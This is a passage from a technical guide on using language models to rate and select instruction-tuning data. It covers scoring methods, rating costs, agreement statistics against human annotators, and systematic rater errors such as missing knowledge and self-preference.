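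Besides using this formula, SelectIT repeats the rating with five wordings of the prompt, averages the scores, and lowers the average when the scores vary. It then combines the scores from LLaMA-2 models of three sizes, with more weight for the larger ones. The different wordings seem to matter most. Selection using them alone found 64% of the examples in SelectIT's final selection, against 18% for the probability formula alone. The final selection was a fifth of the dataset, so a random fifth would have included about as many of those examples as the formula did.

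Token probabilities are easy to get from models that developers run themselves, but not every company that sells access to a model provides them. They are also less informative when a model reasons before scoring, because nearly all the probability then tends to go to one number. A single-digit scale is the most convenient, because a score like 85 may take more than one token.

### LIFT's bonus for length

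Xu and colleagues spread their scores further by combining GPT-4's total with a second score based on length, which they treat as a sign of how much information an example contains. They say only that this score is positively correlated with length. If it added one point for every 50 words, a 400-word route program would go from 68 to 76 while "Dodoma" stayed at 62, and the program's lead would grow from 6 points to 14.

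LIFT rewards length twice, because the explanations criterion already favours longer responses and the formula then applies a bonus for length. The bonus would favour longer responses even if GPT-4's scores did not depend on length. It could therefore explain why LIFT's selected examples are long, so testing GPT-4 for length bias requires looking at its scores before the bonus.

The bonus also treats a long instruction like a long response, though the two may have different effects. On the weaker of Deita's data pools, training on the examples with the longest responses gave a grade of 5.65, compared with 4.93 for random selection and 4.00 for the examples with the longest instructions. Deita's own scoring also favors conversations with more turns, because it adds up the complexity scores of all the turns.

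### What rating costs

Ge and colleagues estimated that rating Alpaca with ChatGPT through an API, a paid connection to a company's model, would cost $12.66 at 2024 prices. Running their own 550-million-parameter scorer on the same data cost $0.02, excluding the time of the language experts who revised its training examples by hand. The SelectIT team estimated that rating the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers would cost $52.02 with ChatGPT and $2,871.56 with GPT-4, compared with $26.68 for their own method on rented hardware. The two ChatGPT estimates differ by a factor of four for about the same number of examples, so published costs are a rough guide at best.

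The cost of rating can be estimated from the number of tokens and current prices. Suppose the scoring guide and three scored examples take 1,000 tokens, the example to rate takes 300, and the reply takes 200. Rating 50,000 examples then takes 65 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for batch jobs, whose results are not needed immediately. The total is 65 × $5 + 10 × $25 = $575. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 and halves its rates for batches. Its *Claude Model Pricing* lists batch rates of $0.50 and $2.50 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning per example, charged as output.

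| Rater | Batch price per million tokens, input / output | 200-token reply | With 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.00 / $25.00 | $575 | $1,825 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.00 / $20.00 | $460 | $1,460 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.50 / $2.50 | $57.50 | $182.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.60 | $12.50 | $42.50 |

These figures seem to be in the right range. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two strong models score 2,000 answers on five criteria. At that rate, 50,000 answers would cost about $1,950. They estimate that human annotation of the same 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the pace and wage assumed earlier for Alpaca, annotators would charge $50,000 for the whole set, so even the most expensive option in the table costs less than 4% of that.

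The developer can save more by putting the scoring guide before the example, as LIFT does. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input that it has recently processed and stored. If all 1,000 shared tokens qualified for the lower price on every call, the input cost for GPT-6 Astra would fall from $325 to about $100.

### Training a small model to copy the rater

Even at these prices, rating tens of millions of examples is expensive. A developer can have a strong rater score a sample, then train a small model to predict those scores and use it to rate the rest.

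*How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts about whether a set of instructions contained a serious failure. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time, and with the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time. GPT-5 cost about $15 per 7,000 examples. At that rate, the 73,000 verdicts cost about $156, while rating 50,000 examples directly would cost about $107, so training a copy would waste money on a single dataset of that size. Rating the 40 million examples in *OpenDataArena* with GPT-5 would cost about $86,000, and a copy would pay for itself many times over.

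Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, needed far fewer ratings. They had DeepSeek-V3 score answers to mathematics and science questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. They then gave the same prompts to small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores from the numbers these models compute internally while reading, rather than from what they wrote. They typically used fewer than 100 training examples per score.

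The classifiers were poor at predicting the exact score, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 50% to 60%. They were much better at separating answers that scored 4 or more from the rest, with an F1 score of 80% to 90%, which may be enough for choosing training data. Li and colleagues added up five of these high-or-low classifications for each answer, for a total from 0 to 5, and trained a model on the top-ranked answers. It performed about as well as a model trained on answers selected by DeepSeek-V3, and both usually beat models trained on randomly selected answers.

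The small model learns the strong rater's mistakes along with its judgment. If DeepSeek-V3 accepts a particular kind of faulty proof, a small model that copies it perfectly will accept it too, and their agreement will be high even though both are wrong.

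## Comparing the ratings with human annotation

To check whether the scores measure what the developer intended, people have to score a sample of the examples themselves. This costs far less than annotating a whole dataset. If two annotators each spend five minutes on each of 250 examples, the work takes about 42 hours in total and costs $1,250 at $30 an hour.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample can contain too few of the examples that matter most. Chen and colleagues trained AlpaGasus only on the roughly 9,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored 4.5 or higher. A random sample of 250 Alpaca examples would include only about 43 of these.

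A better sample includes a set number of examples from every score level, plus extra examples just above and below the cut-off, where a small scoring error can change whether an example is kept. Suppose a developer samples Alpaca this way and asks annotators which examples they would keep. The annotators' answers here are invented.

| ChatGPT's score | Examples in Alpaca | Examples in the sample | Annotators would keep | Estimate for all of Alpaca |
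|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.0 | 13,000 | 50 | 5 | 1,300 |
| 4.0 | 30,000 | 100 | 40 | 12,000 |
| 4.5 or more | 9,000 | 100 | 80 | 7,200 |

The last column multiplies the share in each row by the number of examples at that level. Annotators would keep an estimated 39% of the dataset, or about 20,500 examples, but 80% of the examples above the cut-off, so the ratings help a good deal. However, the cut-off removes 13,300 examples that annotators would have kept, nearly two-thirds of the total. A developer who needs only 9,000 examples can accept this loss, unless the lost examples are mostly of one kind, such as short answers.

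The sample should also cover the different kinds of examples in the dataset, since a rater can agree well with people on average and still misjudge one kind. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, encountered this problem when they studied whether models report facts less faithfully if the facts are false. Two judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and Kimi K3, scored the same sentences from 1 to 5. Kimi K3 scored sentences based on false facts 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. DeepSeek's overall agreement with annotators did not reveal this gap, since 81% of its scores were within one point of theirs. A rater with a similar bias against poems would remove good poems from a training set while its average agreement still looked acceptable.

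### Scoring blind and scoring twice

Annotators should not see the rater's scores, because the scores may influence theirs. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, studied automatic review of the feedback that AI tutors write for students. When their human coders checked the feedback for false or contradictory statements, they could consult labels and explanations from two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-pro. These two models later agreed with the coders much better than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did. Their agreement was 0.30 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.115 to 0.145 for the other two. Because the coders could see the answers from o3 and o3-pro, we can't tell from these figures whether those models were better at finding the errors or had influenced the coders.

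At least two annotators need to score each example independently, and the developer should measure their agreement before they discuss their scores. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), two researchers independently scored 80 requests that programmers had sent to ChatGPT, without seeing ChatGPT's scores for the same requests. They discussed their differences after the team had measured their agreement, and a senior colleague decided the cases they could not resolve.

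Scores that annotators settle by discussion are useful for finding the rater's errors, but less useful for deciding whether the rater is as good as a person. Discussion removes slips, so a rater may match the settled scores more often than it matches either annotator. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had models extract details about human annotation from research papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the settled labels 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators had matched each other (79.2%), but it matched the annotators' individual labels 74.8% of the time.

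Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, made the comparison more even by putting the model in each annotator's place in turn, measuring agreement within each new group, and averaging the results. To check whether a gap between this average and the agreement among the human annotators could be due to chance, they redrew the texts at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both figures each time.

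Readers can judge a comparison with human annotation only if they know what instructions and training the annotators received. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported releasing the annotation guidelines for 34% of 2,667 annotation tasks and described the annotators' training for 19%. Developers of training data should publish the scoring guide with the agreement figures, and report the annotators' expertise and the exact version of the rating model.

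### Keeping some examples unseen

A developer who sees where the rater and the annotators disagree will want to adjust the prompt. After several rounds, the prompt may fit the peculiarities of those 250 examples and do no better on the rest of the dataset. The developer can avoid this by setting aside part of the sample and using it only once, when the prompt is final.

Kochelka and colleagues adjusted their prompt by running DeepSeek on 540 sentences that they had scored themselves. DeepSeek's chance-corrected agreement with their scores was 0.555 on those sentences but 0.350 on 108 unseen ones, which they took as a sign of overfitting. Three other models given the same final prompt changed much less: Kimi K3 went from 0.712 to 0.711, Claude Opus 5 from 0.776 to 0.755, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its low reasoning setting, from 0.700 to 0.750. The rise for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests how much a figure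 from 108 sentences can vary by chance, and DeepSeek's drop was four times as large. On the 540 sentences alone, DeepSeek would have seemed mediocre but perhaps good enough for a cheap judge.

### Measuring agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of examples to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the ratings are worthless. Suppose a human annotator and a language model each sort 100 examples into good and bad, and each calls 90 of them good. Even if their choices were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on about 82 examples.

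| | Annotator: good | Annotator: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater: good | 81 | 9 |
| Rater: bad | 9 | 1 |

They agree on 82 examples. But if the rater had chosen its 90 good examples by lottery, both would be expected to say "good" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the examples and "bad" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which also makes 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

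$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0$$

The rater found one of the ten examples that the annotator called bad. Picking ten of the 100 examples at random would also find one on average. If the rater and the annotator had each called 50 examples good and still agreed on 82, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and kappa would have been 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

Kappa therefore depends on the mix of examples as well as on the rater. For example, a rater that recognises 80% of bad examples and 90% of good ones will agree with the annotators 89% of the time in a dataset where 10% of the examples are bad, giving a kappa of 0.53. In a sample with equal numbers of good and bad examples, the same rater agrees 85% of the time, but kappa is 0.70. Oversampling low-scoring examples can raise kappa in the same way, so the developer should weight each score level by its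 share of the dataset before quoting a figure for the whole. Raw agreement also depends on this mix, so the 80.5% agreement with human majorities that *How2Everything* reported for its small model is hard to interpret without knowing how common serious failures were.

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes sense for categories but not for a scale. *Weighted kappa* counts large differences more heavily. With the usual squared weights,

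$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of examples that received $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Confusing 4 with 5 costs 1, and confusing 1 with 5 costs 16.

The choice between ordinary and weighted kappa can reverse a comparison. Suppose the annotators and two raters all use the scores 1 to 5 equally often. Rater A is one point off on 40% of the examples and matches the annotators on the rest. Rater B matches them on 80%, but on the other 20% it gives a 5 where they gave a 1, or a 1 where they gave a 5. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B, while weighted kappa is 0.90 for A and 0.20 for B. A is much safer for selecting training data, because B gives some of the worst examples the top score.

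Both kinds of kappa compare two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, even if some have skipped some examples:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same example, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of example. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference. The statistic is appropriate when five annotators have each scored part of the sample.

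*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the scores. Spearman's version, the most common, replaces each score with its rank and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Suppose annotators use the scores 2 to 5 equally often and a rater always gives one point less. The rank correlation is then 1, exact agreement is zero, and alpha is about 0.67, right at the 0.667 threshold that Almaghout and colleagues give for tentative agreement. They preferred alpha to correlation because they wanted to know whether annotators agree on how good a translation is, and correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness.

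A developer who plans to keep the best 10,000 examples can use rank correlation, because a rater that is uniformly too strict still puts the examples in the same order. A developer who plans to keep everything that scores at least 4.5 needs alpha or weighted kappa, because a rater that is one point too strict will leave the training set empty. None of these statistics shows where the errors are, so in either case it is worth making a table like the one for Alpaca, with the annotators' verdicts at each score level.

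### What the makers of rating methods checked

In their accounts of the rating process, LIFT, AlpaGasus and DS2 do not report how well the ratings agree with annotators' scores. Xu and colleagues judged LIFT's ratings by how well the scores spread out and how well the trained models performed.

For AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues recruited three people to compare answers from the trained models. This tests the whole method, and a model could improve because its training set was smaller or more uniform even if many individual ratings were wrong. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That supports using GPT-4 to judge answers, but ChatGPT, not GPT-4, rated the training data.

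For DS2, Pang and colleagues show human scores beside the rater's for two examples, both of which their algorithm had flagged as errors. One is the wrong answer about the shooting of Donald Trump. The other answers a request for a sentence containing "canoe", "lake" and "rise" with one about a girl paddling a canoe at sunrise. The rater gave it 5, and a person gave it 3 for "lacking detail". Examples chosen because they look wrong can't show how often the rater's scores are wrong. Pang and colleagues estimate the error rate from the scores of similar examples, without true scores to check against.

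### Testing raters on expert revisions

Ge and colleagues tested raters against human judgments of training examples. They started with 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised to improve fluency, accuracy and the fit between question and response. They kept the 2,541 that had clearly changed and split them at random into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. The models' task was to pick the expert's version over the original for each of the about 254 test examples.

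They tested GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and two small models of their own. One small model, the 550-million-parameter scorer they later used to select data, reads the whole example. The other takes the instruction and input as given and compares only the responses. A second test used 80 questions from a collection called Vicuna, each with answers from two models. Experts had decided which answer was better.

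| Model | Expert revisions | Vicuna answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small scorer, whole example | 84.25% | 78.12% |
| Small model, responses only | 72.44% | 45.00% |
| GPT-4 | 63.19% | 65.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.48% | 56.25% |

In 62.2% of its errors on the revisions, GPT-4 favoured the original. In the other 37.8%, according to Ge and colleagues, it missed subtle changes, which probably means it gave both versions the same score. If so, it favoured the expert's version in about 63% of the pairs, the original in 23% and neither in 14%. Ge and colleagues conclude that experts' preferences differ from those of GPT models. The originals came from text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, so self-preference may partly explain this difference.

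The result depends on every revision being an improvement. Ge and colleagues do not describe checking this by having other people choose between the versions without knowing which was revised. Some edits may have replaced one acceptable phrase with another, and GPT-4 would then lose a point for rating the two versions the same. Without such a check, we also don't know how well a careful person would do. People agreed with each other about 80% of the time when Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose between answers. If agreement were similar here, the scorer's 84% would suggest that it had partly learned to recognise these particular editors.

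The small scorer could have learned what these particular experts liked, because it trained on about 2,000 revisions by the same experts, while GPT-4 had to work this out from a general prompt. That may have happened with the small model that compared only responses, which beat GPT-4 by 9 points on the revisions but did no better than guessing on the Vicuna answers. The scorer that read whole examples held up much better, so it had probably learned something more general. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-4 had also been given some of the revisions, as examples in the prompt or as training data.

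The prompt may also have hurt GPT-4's results. The version that Ge and colleagues published for this task shows both examples and asks how well two assistants performed, with a score from 1 to 10 for each. But the experts had also revised some of the inputs, and asking about the assistants' performance does little to make GPT-4 score an example higher for a clearer input. Ge and colleagues attribute the scorer's lead over their other small model to its use of the revised inputs.

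Then there is the size of the test. The usual 95% margin for a percentage $p$ from $n$ pairs is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.632 \times 0.368}{254}} \approx 0.059$$

or about six points. GPT-4's true figure could lie anywhere from 57% to 69%, and its lead of under six points over GPT-3.5 could be luck. The small scorer's 21-point lead over GPT-4 could not. With the 80 Vicuna questions, GPT-4's margin is over ten points, and the scorer's 13-point lead is no longer clearly beyond chance.

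The test gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4, in late 2023, was poor at detecting what these experts had improved. It is weaker evidence about LIFT, because LIFT's rater mostly has to separate examples that differ far more than an original and its revision, although rating one example at a time makes fine distinctions harder. For example, GPT-4 could miss a smoother phrase and still detect that an answer about Tanzania names the wrong capital.

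### Newer models on other annotation tasks

More recent comparisons cover political texts, translations, programmers' requests and feedback for students, so they are indirect evidence about rating training data. But they used newer models and measured agreement more carefully.

The most favourable comparison is in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, took a yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerned taxes, and answered it for 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, did the same from the same instructions. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' alpha averaged only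 0.28, and those models had an alpha with them between 0.29 and 0.44.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable studies, the models matched a student's answer about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% when they did not. This suggests that a model can often take the place of another annotator. But the students had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more often. Answering a yes-or-no question about a text's topic is also easier than scoring its quality.

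Qian and colleagues show that agreement with human annotation can depend heavily on the type of question. Four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and o3-pro, answered two types of questions about the same tutor feedback. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the feedback suggested a next step, kappa was between 0.458 and 0.517, about as good as the human coders' average of 0.464. On questions that asked for a score from 0 to 2 on qualities such as clarity, specificity and tone, kappa ranged from −0.019 to 0.077, which is close to chance, and adding scored examples to the prompt did not help.

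On the quality scores, o4-mini matched the reference labels 65.7% of the time and the human coders averaged 65.9%, but o4-mini's kappa was 0.077 and the coders' was 0.485. Exact agreement alone would not have shown this difference. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from 16 pieces of feedback that the coders had scored for practice.

Training helped more than prompting. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 100 pieces of feedback with human scores raised kappa for the quality scores to 0.315. Fine-tuning on 45 pieces that also had written explanations gave a kappa of exactly 0 with 67.5% exact agreement, which is what a model would get by giving every text the most common score. Because the second set was less than half the size of the first, it is unclear whether the explanations did any harm. For someone rating training data, 100 careful human scores may help more than another round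 of prompt writing, at least if the criterion is a matter of degree.

Sserunjogi and colleagues' study comes closest to rating the clarity of an instruction. ChatGPT 5.1 and 5.2 scored programmers' requests from 0 to 2 on three qualities. Weighted kappa against the scores the researchers agreed on was 0.526 for context, 0.431 for specificity and 0.316 for verification, meaning how easily someone could check the result. ChatGPT was too strict on context by an average of 0.45 points. A constant difference like this is easy to correct, but verification had almost no average difference, so its low kappa must reflect scattered disagreements.

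Agreement also varied widely between groups of requests, which the averages don't show. For verification, weighted kappa was 0.667 for requests whose code the programmers did not use but 0.073 for requests whose code they did. These groups contain only 16 and 27 requests, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, agreement measured on one kind of instruction may not hold for another.

The translation results are the most discouraging for separating good examples from excellent ones. Almaghout and colleagues compared where annotators and four models had marked errors in a set of English–German and Chinese–English texts. For major errors, the overlap between annotators, measured as an F1 score, was 0.45, and the models reached 0.31 to 0.43. For minor errors, the annotators' overlap was 0.33 and the models' only 0.12 to 0.17. As translations improve, they come to differ mainly in their minor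 errors. The same may well be true of training examples written by strong models, since most of the obvious mistakes are already gone.

### When annotators disagree with each other

In these studies, people often agree poorly with one another. This may be because quality is partly a matter of opinion, so no rater can agree well with everyone, or because the scoring guide is vague, in which case a better guide would help both people and models.

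On the first reading, human agreement limits how well any rater can agree with the annotators, but the limit is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. Suppose every example has a true quality, and each annotator's score is that quality plus random error of the same size. If two annotators' scores have a correlation of $r$, a perfect rater's scores would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with each of them. With $r = 0.36$, that is 0.60. The higher limit might be why the models did slightly better than the students on the less reliable political questions.

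Averaging over $k$ annotators raises the limit to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

which is 0.83 for four annotators with $r = 0.36$. This only works if the disagreement is random. If two annotators want short answers and two want long ones, their average describes a taste that none of them has.

Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence for the second reading. They wrote new instructions for a question about references to an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions, rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

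Some of the students' improvement may have come from having written the new instructions themselves and from classifying the same 100 texts a second time. The models had no memory of the first round, so their gains are better evidence that the instructions helped. Using new texts and new annotators would have made the evidence stronger.

Some disagreement may arise simply because the annotators are not good enough at the task. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, asked 24 students, most of them German speakers, to classify how speakers in English TED talks expressed opinions and feelings. The students did not agree well with each other, and the language models did best when the team compared them with a trained linguist. For an example like the route program, two annotators who have never heard of Dijkstra's algorithm could also agree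 that the answer is accurate, whether or not it is.

Even experts' scores have biases. Qian and colleagues describe a halo effect in which human coders who liked a piece of feedback tended to score it highly on several qualities at once. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored the qualities almost independently. If a developer wants separate scores for accuracy and clarity, some of the model's disagreement with people may therefore be desirable.

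A developer can often find out which explanation applies by asking the annotators to discuss their disagreements. Sometimes one of them has missed an error, and more annotators or more time will help. Sometimes they have understood the criterion differently. The sentence about the canoe is a likely case, since the request did not ask for detail and the guide may not have said whether detail counts. Another is the list of seven Californian crops, which lost a point for accuracy although the instruction required only seven. A rule that a correct response needs only what the instruction asks for would settle both cases. If the annotators still disagree with such rules in place, they probably differ in taste, and the developer has to choose whose taste the model should learn.

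Disagreement among several models can help find the unclear cases. Nakamura and colleagues measured how evenly the 13 models were split on each text, from 0 if they all gave the same answer to 0.5 for an even split. In the more reliable studies, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for the others. Sending annotators the examples on which the models disagree is therefore an efficient way to improve the guide. This will not uncover mistakes that all the models share, so part of the sample still has to be random.

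Better agreement doesn't guarantee a better criterion. Two annotators who score explanations by counting words will always agree with each other and with any rater that uses the same rule, but word count is a poor measure of whether anyone could learn from an explanation. After changing the guide, the annotators should check whether they would want a model to imitate the examples that now score highest.

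## Systematic errors in the ratings and how to correct them

When a rater and the annotators disagree, the developer needs to know whether the rater's error is random or systematic. A random error changes each time the rater scores the example. A systematic error comes back every time, because something about the example triggers it. If the systematic part is $b$ points and the random part has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ ratings has an expected squared error of

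$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1 point, the typical error of an average of $n$ ratings, $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$, is 1.41 points for one rating, 1.12 for four and 1.03 for sixteen, and it never drops below 1 however many ratings are averaged.

An error that shifts every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The harmful errors favour some examples over others, such as those with a mistake the rater can't detect, those by a particular author, or the longest ones. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from models that judge answers to questions, a task similar but not identical to rating training examples.

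### Facts the rater does not know

Missing knowledge probably explains why the DS2 rater gave a 5 to the response denying that Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, which a person scored 1. Pang and colleagues' GPT model was GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, nine months before the shooting. The model probably treated the example as a question with a false premise and a response that sensibly corrected it. Rating the example a hundred more times would have given much the same score. A newer rater's training data would cover the shooting, but it would have the same problem with events after its own cut-off.

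*RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, found that models were significantly less accurate on claims that postdate their training. Models can also misjudge older facts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B accepted an answer that Chad's flag was a plain green rectangle, which was Libya's flag until 2011. It changed its verdict after being given web search results. Search doesn't always help, because an ambiguous question can bring up irrelevant pages, and the judge sometimes reaches the wrong verdict even with the right evidence.

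Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges the same texts with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, so paying for a stronger judge did not make up for the missing source. However, the test favours having the source, because most of its errors contradict a particular document. Without a source, a rater has a better chance of catching errors about facts it may remember from training, such as the capital of Tanzania.

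Some prompts, like the one for the library notice summary, already contain the source. For a question with no input, the developer has to find one, and a bad source can be worse than none. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A few well-chosen paragraphs may be enough, since judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it.

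An incomplete reference can make a judge miss errors it would otherwise catch. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the old and new documents, and in some runs also a record of the replacements. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record. On the 24 answers this affected, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 errors with the documents alone but only 1 when it also had the incomplete record, and GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9. Warning these two models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also led to some false alarms.

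A developer can measure how often the rater misses factual errors by taking 100 responses with verified facts, changing one fact in each (for example, Tanzania's capital from Dodoma to Dar es Salaam), and having the rater score both versions. The rater has missed an error if it scores the false version at least as high as the true one. Half the facts should be newer than the rater's training data. Repeating the test with search results given to the rater will show whether searches are worth paying for.

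### Preference for its own text

A rater may be too generous to text that it or a related model wrote. This may be one reason GPT-4 often favoured the original Alpaca examples over the experts' revisions. The bias could arise in at least two ways. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which model judges gave higher scores than people did to text that a model could easily predict, and a model can easily predict text in its own style. Also, if a model wrote a wrong answer because its training data contained the error, it will probably accept that answer when rating it.

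Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. A common solution is to measure how often the judge picks its own answer when a competitor's is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still exaggerates the bias, because a judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right and may vote for any model's wrong answer. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asks the judge to choose again. They count as self-preference only the difference between how often the judge picks its own wrong answer and how often it picks the other model's.

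| Judge and test | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured over 37,448 pairs exceeds the control. Their abstract uses the complementary figure, 89.6%, for a different quantity, but the individual results fit the 10.4% reading. Most of the effect disappears, but a clear remainder is left in some models, often the larger ones. Some of the samples are tiny, with 20 questions behind the first row of the table, and the models are now old.

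Other work from 2026 still finds the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models check answers against individual requirements that a program could also check, such as using no commas. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed failed requirements in its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. On instruction following, eleven judges had a ratio above 1, up to 1.47, but the result was statistically clear for only two. On coding problems, it was clear for eight, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.

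That ratio of 20 is probably inflated by the problem that Roytburg and colleagues describe. GPT-5 writes code well, so the tests its code fails tend to be hard ones, where it has trouble detecting the error. Weaker models also fail easy tests, and GPT-5 detects those failures. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio compares failures without matching them by difficulty.

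Ansari and colleagues measured how much models favour their own answers. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced it by 0.09 places, so a developer gains little by hiding them.

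This design controls for differences in answer quality, but it can't show whether a model favors its own answers because it prefers their style or because it repeats the mistakes it made in them. It also doesn't show which judgments are right, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. The scores were less consistent than the ranks. On a scale of 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less. Terra still ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing answers, so it probably scored all answers strictly.

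A smaller study, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), does have human scores. It collected feedback from OpenAI's o1 and from teaching assistants on 90 student answers, and three researchers scored the feedback without knowing who wrote it. They gave the model's feedback 8.5 out of 10, and the model rated its own feedback higher. A lenient rater would score everyone's feedback higher, so this suggests a bias toward the model's own text only if the gap between the model's scores and the researchers' is larger for its own feedback than for the teaching assistants'.

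The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Roytburg and colleagues do not deny that some models favour their own text, and the other studies find that the effect varies enormously between models. The remedy a developer needs depends on the cause. Switching to a rater from another model family will help if the current one favours its own style, but if the problem is failure to identify the correct answer, the new rater will help only if it is better at identifying it.

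Comparing two raters from different model families can measure their combined self-preference without human annotators. Suppose rater G gives G's responses an average of 4.4 and C's responses 4.0, while rater C gives G's responses 4.1 and its own 4.2. G rates its own responses 0.4 points above C's, and C rates G's responses 0.1 points below its own. The gap of 0.5 points is the two raters' combined self-preference, because the raters' strictness and the quality of the responses cancel out. Only human scores can show how much of the gap comes from each rater.

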